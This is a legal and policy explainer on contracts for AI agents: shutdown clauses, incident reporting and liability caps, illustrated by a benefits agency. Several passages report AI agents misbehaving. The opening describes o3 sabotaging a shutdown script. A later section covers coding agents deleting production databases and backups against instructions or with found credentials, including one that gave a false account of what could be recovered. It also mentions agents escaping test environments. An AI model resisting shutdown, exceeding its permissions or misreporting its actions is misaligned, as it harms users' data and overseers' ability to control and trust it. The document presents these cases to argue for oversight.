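Palisade Research, a non-profit, published tests in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. The stop must therefore work from outside the model, so a prompt telling the agent to halt on request is not enough. The agency should be able to cancel the agent's passwords for the claims database and the email system, and the integrator's ordinary software should refuse to pass on further requests.

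Developers are also trying to train models to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

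A customer could ask a vendor to warrant that its model follows such a code. If the model resisted a stop, the warranty would give the customer a claim against the vendor but would not stop the model, so the customer would still need an external switch.

OpenAI's fail-closed design, in which a broken control system blocks all output, is worth copying for the benefits agent. The agent would request permission from the agency's own server before each claim and wait if it received no response. If that server were down for two hours a year, about 500 claims would be late. The same design could be dangerous in software that sends out ambulances, where stopping may do more harm than a flawed answer. The contract should therefore state whether the system stops or keeps running when its controls fail.

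### How much to switch off

Managers hesitate to shut down a whole system, particularly when the evidence is weak. A clause that provides several levels of shutdown lets them act earlier. The last column of the table assumes that a caseworker takes 20 minutes to decide a claim and works eight hours a day.

| Degree of stop | What the agent still does | When it fits | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
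| Halt one task | Decides all other claims | A single claim contains corrupt documents | None beyond the usual staff |
| Remove a tool | Approves claims and drafts refusals, but can't issue them | Refusals look wrong and approvals look sound | 6 to decide 140 refusals a day |
| Return to an earlier version | Everything, as it did before the update | A recent update caused the fault | None if the old version works |
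| Hand the work to people | Nothing | Nobody knows the cause | 9 for urgent claims, 84 for all |
| Withdraw the system | Nothing, and the agency cancels its access to all data | An intruder controls the agent, or an authority has banned it | The same, until a replacement is ready |

Removing a tool is probably the most useful of these for a benefits agency. If the agent can no longer issue refusals, it can keep approving claims while people decide the rest. But a severe fault can give caseworkers more refusals than they can review. If the agent wrongly proposed to refuse another 30% of claims, there would be about 740 refusals a day to review, which would take about 31 people. The agency should then move to the next degree instead of letting six tired reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes.

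Returning a system to an earlier version can make a failure worse. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven, which then ran the obsolete code too. The firm would have done better with a switch that blocked all orders.

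An earlier version of the benefits agency's agent may also rely on benefit rules or database fields that have since changed. The contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version ready and to run it on a few hundred recent claims each month. The vendor can promise this only while the model developer keeps the old model available.

### What the clause should fix

A usable clause settles these choices before anyone needs them. The agency might fill them in like this:

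| Term | The benefits agency's choice | What happens if the contract omits it |
|---|---|---|
| People | The shift leader on duty or either of two named deputies, each acting alone | Staff look for a director who is on holiday |
| Trigger | Any reason, plus an automatic pause at 30 refusals in an hour | The parties argue about whether the fault is serious enough |
| Time to halt | Five minutes from the order, as shown in the log | The vendor promises to act "promptly" and does so after the weekend |
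| Safe state | Undecided claims stay open, letters wait and existing payments continue | The vendor treats a crash as a safe halt |
| Half-finished actions | A list of affected claims within one hour, then completion or reversal of each | Some claimants have a refusal on file but never receive a letter |
| Fallback | Nine trained caseworkers start on urgent claims within two hours | Claims pile up until the agency restarts a faulty agent |
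| Restart | Written approval from two managers after the agent passes agreed tests | The vendor restarts when its engineers think they have found the fault |
| Drills | Four a year, one of them unannounced | The agency discovers that the button fails when it needs it |

One person should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should take two, because a needless stop does much less harm than a delayed one. If a shift leader stops the agent for an hour without cause, 250 claims are late, whereas waiting an hour for permission during a severe fault means the agent wrongly refuses 75 people. The contract should also rule out any penalty for a stop ordered in good faith, and the agency should tell its own staff that it won't penalize them for one either.

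Handling half-finished actions takes the most technical work. If the agent takes six minutes per claim, about 25 claims are in progress at any moment, each at one of its 12 logged steps. One claimant may have a refusal in the database but no letter, and so not know that an appeal deadline might be running. Another may have been sent an approved payment that the agent has not yet recorded, and the agent could pay it again after a restart. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique number that the database will accept only once. The vendor then completes or undoes each interrupted action. The contract should always require the vendor to undo interrupted refusals.

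The restart conditions should depend on what went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. The company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored access, at first to a limited degree, only after it had built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and given users more control.

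The benefits agency could do the same on a small scale by adding the wrongly refused claims to its test set. On the first day after a restart, the agent might handle 200 claims, with caseworkers checking every decision. There will be pressure to go faster. If nine caseworkers decided 1,000 urgent claims during a five-day stop and another 9,000 are waiting, the agent could probably clear the backlog in a night. But if the repair had failed, the agent would repeat the fault 9,000 times before anyone came to work.

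Drills test whether these shutdown terms work. In each one, the shift leader orders a stop on the live system, and someone compares the time of the order with the time of the agent's last action in the log. Vendors may resist because a drill counts as downtime. If the vendor has promised 99.5% availability over 2,000 working hours a year, it is allowed ten hours of downtime, and four half-hour drills would use a fifth of that. The agency should agree to exclude drills from the calculation. In return, it can require the vendor to fix a failed stop within ten working days and then repeat the drill.

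### The price of a staffed fallback

Contracts often name "manual processing" as the fallback without specifying who would do it. Processing 2,000 claims a day at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours, a full day's work for 84 people. If a caseworker costs €30 an hour, that comes to €20,000 a day, more than four times the agent's fee. Keeping such a team all year would cost €5 million, leaving the agency no financial reason to buy the agent.

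A smaller team can protect the people who would suffer most from a delay. Suppose one claim in ten is urgent because the claimant has no other income or faces eviction. Deciding those 200 claims takes nine people and costs €2,000 a day. The other 1,800 wait, so this works if the stop lasts several days, but not several months. The contract should define which claims are urgent, and sorting them must not depend on the agent, which will be off.

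The nine people also have to stay in practice. Staff who haven't decided a claim for two years will be slow, and the rules will have changed. The agency could have them take turns deciding a random 1% of claims by hand throughout the year. That is 20 claims a day, or €200 of staff time, which adds about €50,000 a year, or 4%, to the cost of the contract. If the AI agent also decides these claims without issuing the results, the agency can continuously compare its decisions with the staff's and might notice the next fault sooner.

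### When the vendor stops the service

A fallback team also protects the agency when someone else stops the system. Developers' standard terms give them wide powers to suspend customers. In mid-2025, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if a supplier cut it off, or if it reasonably believed that its service was at risk or that a customer was breaking its usage rules. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give written notice but accepted no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's business terms also allowed suspension for security risks and serious breaches of its usage policies. Google Cloud's terms gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspension, but allowed immediate suspension in cases such as a threat to the service or to other customers.

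Google's 24-hour period is longer, but it starts when Google notifies its own customer, which may be the integrator. If Google sent a warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the period would end on Saturday, before the benefits agency had heard about the warning. The contract should require the integrator to forward any warning within two hours, including at weekends.

A developer's usage policy can prohibit the use an agency has planned. The policy that OpenAI published in October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. An agent that refuses benefit claims on its own seems to break that rule from the first day, even if it makes no mistakes. Microsoft applies a code of conduct to customers of its AI services in addition to its acceptable-use policy, so a customer may have several documents to check.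 Before signing, the agency should describe its use to the integrator and have the integrator get the developer's written confirmation that the policy allows it. If the developer insists on human review, six caseworkers could decide all the proposed refusals for €1,400 a day, or €350,000 a year. The agency should know this cost before it compares bids.

Asking the vendor to give up suspension altogether would be unwise. A vendor can see an attack spreading across hundreds of customers before any one of them notices. It can also refuse to take part if an agency starts using the agent unlawfully, when the agency is unlikely to stop the agent itself. The vendor's power to suspend is a safety control as well as a risk to the customer, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly over how much of that power a vendor should keep.

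The agency can ask to narrow the vendor's right to suspend service. The vendor should suspend only the affected account or function, give its reasons and restore service as soon as the cause is resolved. Except in emergencies, it should give ten working days' notice, during which the agency can correct the breach. The EU model clauses forbid suspension only during disputes over the vendor's fee for an audit. The agency can extend that protection to every disputed bill, if it pays the undisputed part. It should also keep access to its logs during a suspension, because claimants will continue to appeal earlier decisions.

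The agency still needs an alternative in case the vendor or developer uses its power anyway. *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026) advises customers to ask what their "plan B" is before a tool becomes embedded in their work. Walter, a US business lawyer, suggests a transition period on the existing version and a right to export data and configurations in a usable format. Those terms help when a vendor withdraws a product in an orderly way, but after a sudden suspension the agency would need a second developer's model that already works with the agent. Running 500 old claims through that model every week would cost €100 a week in model use, or about €5,000 a year. The integrator would charge more than that to adapt the model's instructions and keep them up to date. The second model should run in a different company's cloud, because otherwise one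 frozen account could stop both.

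## Incident clauses: notice, evidence and repair

Stopping the agent protects future claimants but does not help the people it has already refused, and the agency may not yet know who they are or what went wrong. An incident clause sets out what the vendor and the agency must do next. But it applies only to events that meet the contract's definition of an incident, which drafters often copy from computer security, where the typical incident is a break-in or a leak.

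### Why a data-breach definition misses AI failures

GSA's March draft took its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal information-security law. The definition covers any event that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a computer system, and any violation of law or of a security policy. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach is narrower because it requires a breach of security.

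The double counting of salaries fits neither definition well, because nobody broke in, no data leaked and the service never went down. The agency could argue that an unlawful refusal is a violation of law and therefore an incident. But a vendor's engineer who finds the bug and has to decide whether to phone the agency is unlikely to read a security definition that way.

A better clause for the agency would define an incident as any of these events, confirmed or suspected, whatever the cause:

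- the agent wrongly refuses five or more claimants within 30 days for what looks like the same reason;
- the agent takes or attempts an action outside its written permissions, even if no harm follows;
- the agent's results fall below an agreed measure of quality;
- someone gains unauthorised access to the agent, its instructions or its data.

The threshold of five keeps ordinary mistakes from counting as incidents. If every wrongful refusal counted, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 500 a year, and staff would soon stop reading the notices.

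The double counting causes two people to be wrongly refused every working day, so the fault passes the threshold on the third day. The definition doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the fault by then, but once someone does, the vendor can't dispute that its duties apply.

For a second case, suppose the agent is only allowed to read the tax register, but finds an old password and uses it to correct a claimant's address there. The new address is right and nobody is harmed. The security definition probably covers this, though a vendor might argue that the password was valid. Under the agency's definition, even a failed attempt counts as an incident, which is sensible because the same password might let the agent change a bank account number.

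A silent drop in quality is the hardest case. An update might make the agent worse at reading scanned payslips and raise its errors of all kinds from 1% to 2%, with no obvious pattern. If staff decide 20 random claims a day by hand, the clause could set the threshold at nine agent errors in that sample over 20 working days. At the old error rate, the agency would expect four errors and would see nine or more by chance in about 2% of these periods. At the new rate, it would expect eight, so the chance of reaching the threshold is only 41% in the first period and about 79% within three. By the end of the third period, the drop would have caused some 1,200 extra errors. Because this part of the definition can take so long to detect a drop, the agency still needs its weekly tests.

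### GSA's 72 hours

The 72-hour deadline is older than AI procurement. The Pentagon's standard clause on cyber incidents, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), defines rapid reporting as reporting within 72 hours of discovering an incident.

GSA's March draft gave the vendor or its service provider the same 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a confirmed or suspected incident and file a form with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Daily updates had to follow until the parties resolved the incident. The first notice had to describe, as far as was known, the incident's scope, the data potentially affected, the immediate repairs, the timetable for a full solution and the steps to prevent a repeat. These requirements are sensible, but an AI clause should also require the number of decisions affected. The draft also let either company make the report, so each could assume the other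 had done it.

Some deadlines were shorter. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* gave a range of one to 72 hours. The one-hour figure probably comes from FedRAMP, whose incident procedures overrode the contract where the two conflicted.

The vendor and its service provider also had to preserve logs and other evidence for at least 90 days to support law enforcement investigations. The draft counted those days from the incident, so if someone discovered it after 60 days, only 30 remained. The Pentagon's clause avoids this problem by counting its 90 days from the contractor's report.

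The June redraft kept the 72-hour deadline and the daily updates for incidents affecting the handling of government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The redraft also required immediate notice of emergency changes, followed by a description of any available repair or rollback, Letson and colleagues report.

The June redraft's other 72-hour notice applied to any known failure to comply. In the final text it applies only to material violations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so vendors have more room to decide that a failure is too small to report. Will and Zava both describe the seven-day notice of changes that degrade performance, but neither mentions daily updates or 90-day preservation in the final clause. A drafter who wants those two terms should write them into the contract rather than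 assume they survived.

The seven-day duty comes closest to covering bad decisions, but it applies only when the AI service changes. If the payroll database switched from monthly to weekly salary figures and the agent misread them, the duty might not apply because the agent itself hadn't changed. A small provision in the March draft helps here because it required a channel through which the government could report operational concerns "without requiring incident classification". Caseworkers are often the first to notice strange refusals, and they shouldn't have to classify a problem before they report it.

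### Legal clocks and the vendor's notice

Several laws set their own reporting deadlines, and the customer often needs facts from the vendor to meet them.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after awareness; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
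| GDPR | Customer, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Covered organisations, including central government bodies | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| DORA | Banks and other financial companies, to their regulator | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report a month after the update |
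| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so in practice it will not apply to the benefits agent until December 2027. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Refusals that discriminate against disabled claimants would probably qualify. A miscounted salary might not qualify, unless the loss of income made someone seriously ill.

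The 15-day reporting period can start when the customer becomes aware of the incident, even though the provider has to report it. If the customer waits ten days before telling the provider, the provider may have only five left. The contract should therefore require each side to notify the other promptly.

The opposite problem is more common. Suppose the agent overwrites the bank details of 3,000 claimants while tidying up the claims database. This is a security incident even under the older definitions, and the vendor has promised notice within 72 hours of discovery.

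| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The vendor's engineers discover the overwritten records |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | Claimants report missing payments, and the agency realises that it has a serious incident |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The agency's early warning under NIS2 is due; a bank in the same position would normally owe its first DORA report by now |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The vendor's 72 hours end, and it sends its notice on time |
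| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The agency's 72-hour reports under NIS2 and the GDPR are due |

The agency's first report is due 42 hours before the vendor has to tell it anything. An early warning can contain little detail, so the agency could still file one on Tuesday, but it will miss the deadline if its staff wait for the vendor to explain the missing payments. For the fuller reports, the agency has six hours after the vendor's deadline to find out how many people the fault affected and what the agent did to their records.

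If no claimant had complained, the agency would probably not have missed any deadline. European data protection regulators generally treat a customer as aware of a breach once its supplier reports it, so the vendor's silence would have delayed the start of the GDPR reporting period. But the 3,000 claimants would have waited longer for their money.

Delays also add up along the supply chain. If the cloud company has 72 hours to tell the integrator and the integrator has another 72 to tell the agency, a fault discovered on Monday morning may not reach the agency until Sunday morning. The agency should ask for a phone call within eight hours of the first suspicion, at any time of day, and answers to its urgent questions within four hours. In the example, the vendor would have called by 5 p.m. on Monday.

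Vendors resist early notice because they fear it will count as an admission of fault. The contract can provide that a notice is not an admission of fault and that the vendor may correct it later without penalty. The vendor can also fairly ask for a short first notice, since its engineers will be busy with the repair.

### From the first call to the final report

The agency could set these duties and deadlines:

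| Step | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The vendor monitors the agreed measures and checks whether faults reported by other customers affect the agency | Continuous |
| First notice | The vendor phones the agency's duty officer, then confirms the known facts in writing | 8 hours after first suspicion |
| Preservation | The vendor stops all deletion and gives the agency a copy of the evidence | Before any repair, and within 24 hours |
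| Joint investigation | Each side names a lead, and the agency may question engineers and use the test system | Starts the next working day |
| Correction | The vendor lists every affected claim, and caseworkers decide them again | List in 2 working days, decisions in 10 |
| Notice to affected people | The agency writes to each person on the list | 5 working days after receiving the list |
| Report on causes | The vendor explains the fault, why the tests missed it and what has changed | 20 working days |

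Repairing a fault can destroy evidence of its cause. An engineer who fixes the salary calculation at once may overwrite the code that caused the error. Article 73 will require providers to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Where that article doesn't apply, the agency should still require the vendor to preserve evidence before making the repair, by copying the logs, system instructions, tool code and settings and sending the agency a hash of the copy. The vendor shouldn't delay a halt to make the copy, because halting the system destroys little evidence if the logs are stored elsewhere.

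The model is harder to preserve because the integrator usually can't copy it. The integrator can record the exact version and ask the developer to keep it available for the investigation, a promise the flow-down terms should also include. The agency should keep the evidence until every appeal and lawsuit about the incident has ended, but delete personal details that aren't needed for those proceedings.

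Vendors often have their lawyers commission the incident investigation so that they can claim legal privilege and withhold the report. The contract should entitle the agency to the facts, evidence and test results, whoever commissions the investigation, but let the vendor keep its legal advice confidential.

Good logs make the correction much cheaper. Suppose the double counting ran for 60 working days, during which the agent decided 120,000 claims, about 2,400 of them from people with two part-time jobs. If caseworkers reviewed all 2,400 at 20 minutes each, they would need 800 hours, which would cost €24,000 at €30 an hour. With the tool calls in the log, software can recalculate the incomes and pick out the roughly 120 people whom the fault pushed over the limit. Reviewing only those claims would take 40 hours and cost €1,200.

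The 120 people may not know that anything went wrong, because a letter saying that their income is too high looks like any other refusal. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about some data breaches, but it has no equivalent rule for a wrong decision by an AI system, and national law on reopening decisions varies. So the agency should commit in advance to writing to everyone affected. The letter should give the corrected decision and the amount owed, and say that the agency will accept a late appeal. The agency should send the letter itself, because a claimant may mistake one from an unknown software company for a scam.

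### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the US company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's screenshots of the chat and replies by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The agent's messages described running the command without permission and attributed this to panic after a database query returned no results. As with a refused claim, a record of what the model did is better evidence than the model's explanation of it.

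The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. A customer who had believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten what remained.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code.

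A notice deadline would not have helped Lemkin, who discovered the deletion before Replit did. A permissions annex would have helped more if it had required Replit to block the agent from the production database through its access settings, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat. An incident clause could also have required a Replit engineer to check the backups and confirm within an hour what the company could restore. The agency's definition of an incident would have covered the event from the first unauthorised command, but a definition based on lasting loss might not have covered it because the data was recovered.

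A case from April 2026 involved more companies. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the agent hit a password problem while working on a test system, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Railway kept the backups in the same volume. The newest separate copy was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

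PocketOS depended on a tool maker, a model developer and a host. The host was best able to repair the damage, though it had not supplied the agent. The benefits agency's contract should therefore require at least one backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete. The flow-down clause should require the host to keep deleted data recoverable for a set period, such as 30 days, and to answer the agency's emergency calls directly.

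### Failures in the developer's own tests

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December. A customer whose agent runs on either company's model would reasonably want to know whether its version could do the same.

Customers currently have no general right to learn of a developer's safety incidents, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires the developer to inform them. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state of California and are exempt from public-records requests. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable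 general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The GSA clause doesn't fill the gap either, because a failure the developer finds in an unreleased model doesn't change the service the government uses. The vendor may also not know about the failure.

Developers have fair arguments against a broad right to notice. They run tests to find failures, so a duty to report each one would bury customers in notices and might discourage the most thorough tests. Details of an escape could also help attackers repeat it before the developer has fixed the flaw. These arguments are weaker once an agent has reached a real system outside the test, because the failure has then affected someone and the developer's other customers may be relying on the same safeguard that failed.

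A customer whose version shares the affected model or safeguard could ask for notice if the agent took an unauthorised action outside the test environment, or if the failure led the developer to restrict its own use of the model. The notice could be a confidential summary, sent within five working days of the repair or 30 days of discovery, whichever comes first. It would list the affected versions and the tools the customer should switch off in the meantime.

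A large bank might get that term from a developer, but the benefits agency probably won't. The agency can still require the integrator to follow the developer's public incident reports and system cards, forward anything relevant within two working days, and state in writing whether the agent is exposed. For example, if the developer reported that a model had used passwords left in files, the integrator would have to search the agent's files for passwords and cancel any it found.

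## Dividing losses between vendor and customer

Quick notice and repair reduce the damage from an incident, but someone still has to pay for what remains. If the benefits agency doesn't negotiate how to divide that loss, the vendor's standard terms will usually apply, and they tend to leave most of it with the customer.

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent wrongly refuse 2% of claims, and nobody catches it for 30 working days. This affects 40 people a day, or 1,200 in total. Each wrongful refusal costs the agency €4,000, of which €2,800 is compensation for harm such as rent arrears and €1,200 pays for appeals, lawyers and extra staff. The benefit is not part of the loss, because the agency owed it anyway. The total loss is €4.8 million, or four years' fees.

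### Standard terms of the large developers

The agency's vendor is an integrator, so the agency may never see the developer's terms. Those terms still matter because they limit what the integrator can recover from the developer when the model causes a loss, and few integrators will willingly promise a customer much more than they can recover.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the company's models and their outputs "as is", with no warranty of accuracy. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but not that their outputs would be accurate. Google Cloud (2025) disclaims all warranties except those expressly given in its agreement. In separate terms for AI services, Google Cloud adds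 that generative AI is "not designed for or intended to meet Customer's regulatory, legal, or other obligations".

All three companies exclude most indirect losses and cap most of the rest at one year's fees.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or a breach of confidentiality or of OpenAI's security measures | Excluded |
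| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Main items outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud and infringement of the other party's intellectual property |
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

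OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from the new version that similarly excludes indirect losses, and the site's automated summary lists the same 12-month cap. Google Cloud lists no change to its liability section between October 2025 and the summer of 2026. In 2025, Microsoft's standard customer agreement also tied its liability cap for subscriptions to 12 months' payments.

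Direct losses are broadly those that follow naturally from a breach, while indirect losses depend on the customer's particular circumstances. Courts in different countries distinguish them differently, so some contracts list the losses they exclude. The list in Anthropic's terms includes the "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services". If the benefits agency bought the model directly on those terms and the service failed, the agency could not recover the €20,000 a day for 84 replacement caseworkers.

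### Copyright cover and the customer's own duties

The developers accept uncapped liability mainly for intellectual property. If a publisher sues a customer because the model's output copied a book, the developer defends the case and pays the judgment. This makes sense because the developer chose the training data and the risk is much the same for every customer.

The cover has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), it does not apply if the customer ignored or disabled a filter or safety feature, altered the output, used it in combination with other companies' products, had no right to use the input, or should have known that the output infringed. Google covers only unmodified output from services on a published list, and for several models Google Cloud limits the list to generally available versions, so preview versions may not be covered. The Customer Copyright Commitment, announced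 in 2023, also requires customers to keep Microsoft's filters on.

Anthropic likewise excludes claims that arise from combining its services with technology or content it did not supply. An agent always combines a developer's model with an integrator's code and a customer's data, so the integrator should ask the developer to confirm in writing which combinations remain covered. Even full copyright cover would do little for the benefits agency, because a letter refusing housing benefit is unlikely to infringe copyright.

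The terms also make the customer indemnify the developer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement covers claims related to the customer's applications, and Google's covers claims arising from them. Neither indemnity has a cap. If someone who was refused a benefit sued the developer, the integrator could end up paying for the developer's defence. Anthropic asks for less, but its indemnity includes claims related to the customer's inputs, such as a person's benefit application.

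A customer that breaks OpenAI's use restrictions also loses its own protection against liability for indirect losses. Those restrictions incorporate OpenAI's usage policies, including the ban on high-stakes decisions without human review. An integrator whose agent refuses claims without human review could therefore be liable to OpenAI for indirect losses, even if every decision was correct.

Developers have extended these duties to agents. OpenAI's current service terms make customers responsible for the actions of its agentic features and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". In its healthcare addendum, which covers work close to the benefits agency's own, OpenAI disclaims liability for customers' "billing, coding, or claims activities". ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google extended its ban on "high-risk activities" to AI agents. Google has defined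 these as activities in which a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. That definition covers ambulance dispatch but apparently not benefit decisions.

Smaller vendors often offer less. TermScout, a US company that rates contracts, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, in figures published in March 2025 with Stanford University's CodeX centre. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, and 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation. These percentages count every vendor equally, so they are a better guide to a mid-sized integrator's terms than to those of the largest developers.

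### How much a cap leaves unpaid

The faulty update costs the agency €160,000 per working day, while the agent's fee is €4,800. The agency's recovery therefore depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. The table assumes that the vendor is liable for the whole loss up to the cap.

| Duration of the fault | People affected | Loss | Vendor pays with a cap of one year's fees (€1.2 million) | Vendor pays with a cap of three years' fees (€3.6 million) |
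|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 200 | €0.8 million | 100% | 100% |
| 15 working days | 600 | €2.4 million | 50% | 100% |
| 30 working days | 1,200 | €4.8 million | 25% | 75% |
| 60 working days | 2,400 | €9.6 million | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Under the lower cap, the vendor's liability stops growing halfway through the eighth day. The agency pays for every refusal after that, so the damages no longer give the vendor a reason to hurry. Catching the fault in five days saves €4 million and keeps the whole loss under the lower cap.

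The wording of a cap can reduce these amounts. "Fees paid in the previous 12 months" is a small sum early in a contract, when faults are probably most likely. After three months the agency has paid €300,000, so the vendor would owe about 6% of the €4.8 million. The agency should ask for a fixed amount or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. If a single cap covers the whole contract, one fault can also use it up and leave nothing for a second. Resetting the cap each year mostly solves this.

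An exclusion of indirect losses can make a higher cap almost worthless. If a court treated the compensation to claimants as indirect, the agency could claim only the other €1,200 per person, or €1.44 million. Raising the cap from one year's fees to three would then add only €240,000 to what it recovers. So the agency should negotiate the definition of loss before the size of the cap. The contract can state that compensation to claimants, the cost of deciding claims again and the wages of replacement staff count as direct losses.

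The integrator has a similar problem with its own suppliers. If the benefits agency is its only customer, the integrator pays the developer and the cloud company a combined €100,000 a year. When the developer's new model causes the fault, the integrator owes the agency €1.2 million under the lower cap but can recover at most €100,000 from those suppliers. It may recover nothing, because a developer that never promised accuracy has probably not broken its contract.

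### Terms that move the loss

A cap matters only if the vendor is liable. Under "as is" terms, the agency would have to prove that the vendor was careless or broke some other promise. A warranty of tested performance would give the agency a simpler case. For example, the vendor could warrant that the agent will wrongly refuse no more than one claim in 1,000, with an annex setting out how the rate is measured.

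A vendor with good test results can promise an error rate for a language model, even though nobody can guarantee any single answer. In the 30-day example, the warranty would allow 60 wrongful refusals among the 60,000 claims. The vendor would be responsible for the other 1,140 wrongful refusals, a loss of €4.56 million.

The agency could ask for an indemnity against claims by people whom the agent wrongly refused. It should also cover compensation that the agency pays voluntarily. Anthropic's copyright indemnity covers court judgments and sums that an arbitrator awards under a settlement Anthropic has approved. If the indemnity for wrongful refusals had similar wording, an agency that wrote to all 1,200 people and paid them promptly could recover less than one that waited for them to sue.

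Service credits are automatic reductions in the fee when a service misses a target. They are easy to collect because the customer doesn't have to prove a loss, but the usual target is availability, and the faulty agent was available throughout. The parties could add a target for wrongful refusals, but even a credit equal to the entire fee for the 30 days would give the agency only €144,000, or 3% of its loss. The contract should therefore preserve other remedies, which standard service agreements often exclude.

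Vendors will usually accept higher caps for a few named harms more readily than a high cap for everything. The agency could propose these:

| Type of loss | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary breaches, such as a late report | One year's fees |
| Wrongful refusals above the warranted rate | Three years' fees, in addition to the ordinary cap |
| Breach of security or confidentiality | Three years' fees, in addition to the ordinary cap |
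| Intellectual-property claims | No cap |
| Deliberate misconduct, including altering logs or hiding an incident | No cap |

The last row is worth defending in negotiations because it costs an honest vendor nothing. Without it, a vendor that had already reached its liability cap would owe no further damages for deleting the evidence.

### Little help from the templates

Neither public template contains a full set of these terms. The EU model clauses include an indemnity for claims about intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, but it doesn't cover harmful outputs in general. A low liability cap in the main agreement could limit even that indemnity.

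A refused claimant might argue that counting a salary twice is inaccurate processing of personal data, which the GDPR forbids. If a court agreed, the data-protection indemnity could cover some wrongful refusals. The agency shouldn't depend on that argument when it can add a sentence that names wrongful refusals.

The GSA clause deals with a narrower cost, that of decommissioning (removing) a system. A US executive order of July 2025 on ideological neutrality in AI directed agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning if a vendor's failure to comply led to termination. The final GSA clause caps this charge after termination for cause at 25% of the value of the affected order, or €300,000 for a one-year order the size of the benefits agency's. That would pay for 15 days of fully manual processing if the parties agreed that decommissioning included replacement staff, which a careful drafter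 would spell out.

None of that money compensates people for refusals made before the termination. The standard terms for US government purchases of commercial products have also long excluded consequential damages for defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Without a performance warranty, federal customers may therefore have no claim for the harm that bad decisions cause.

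### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

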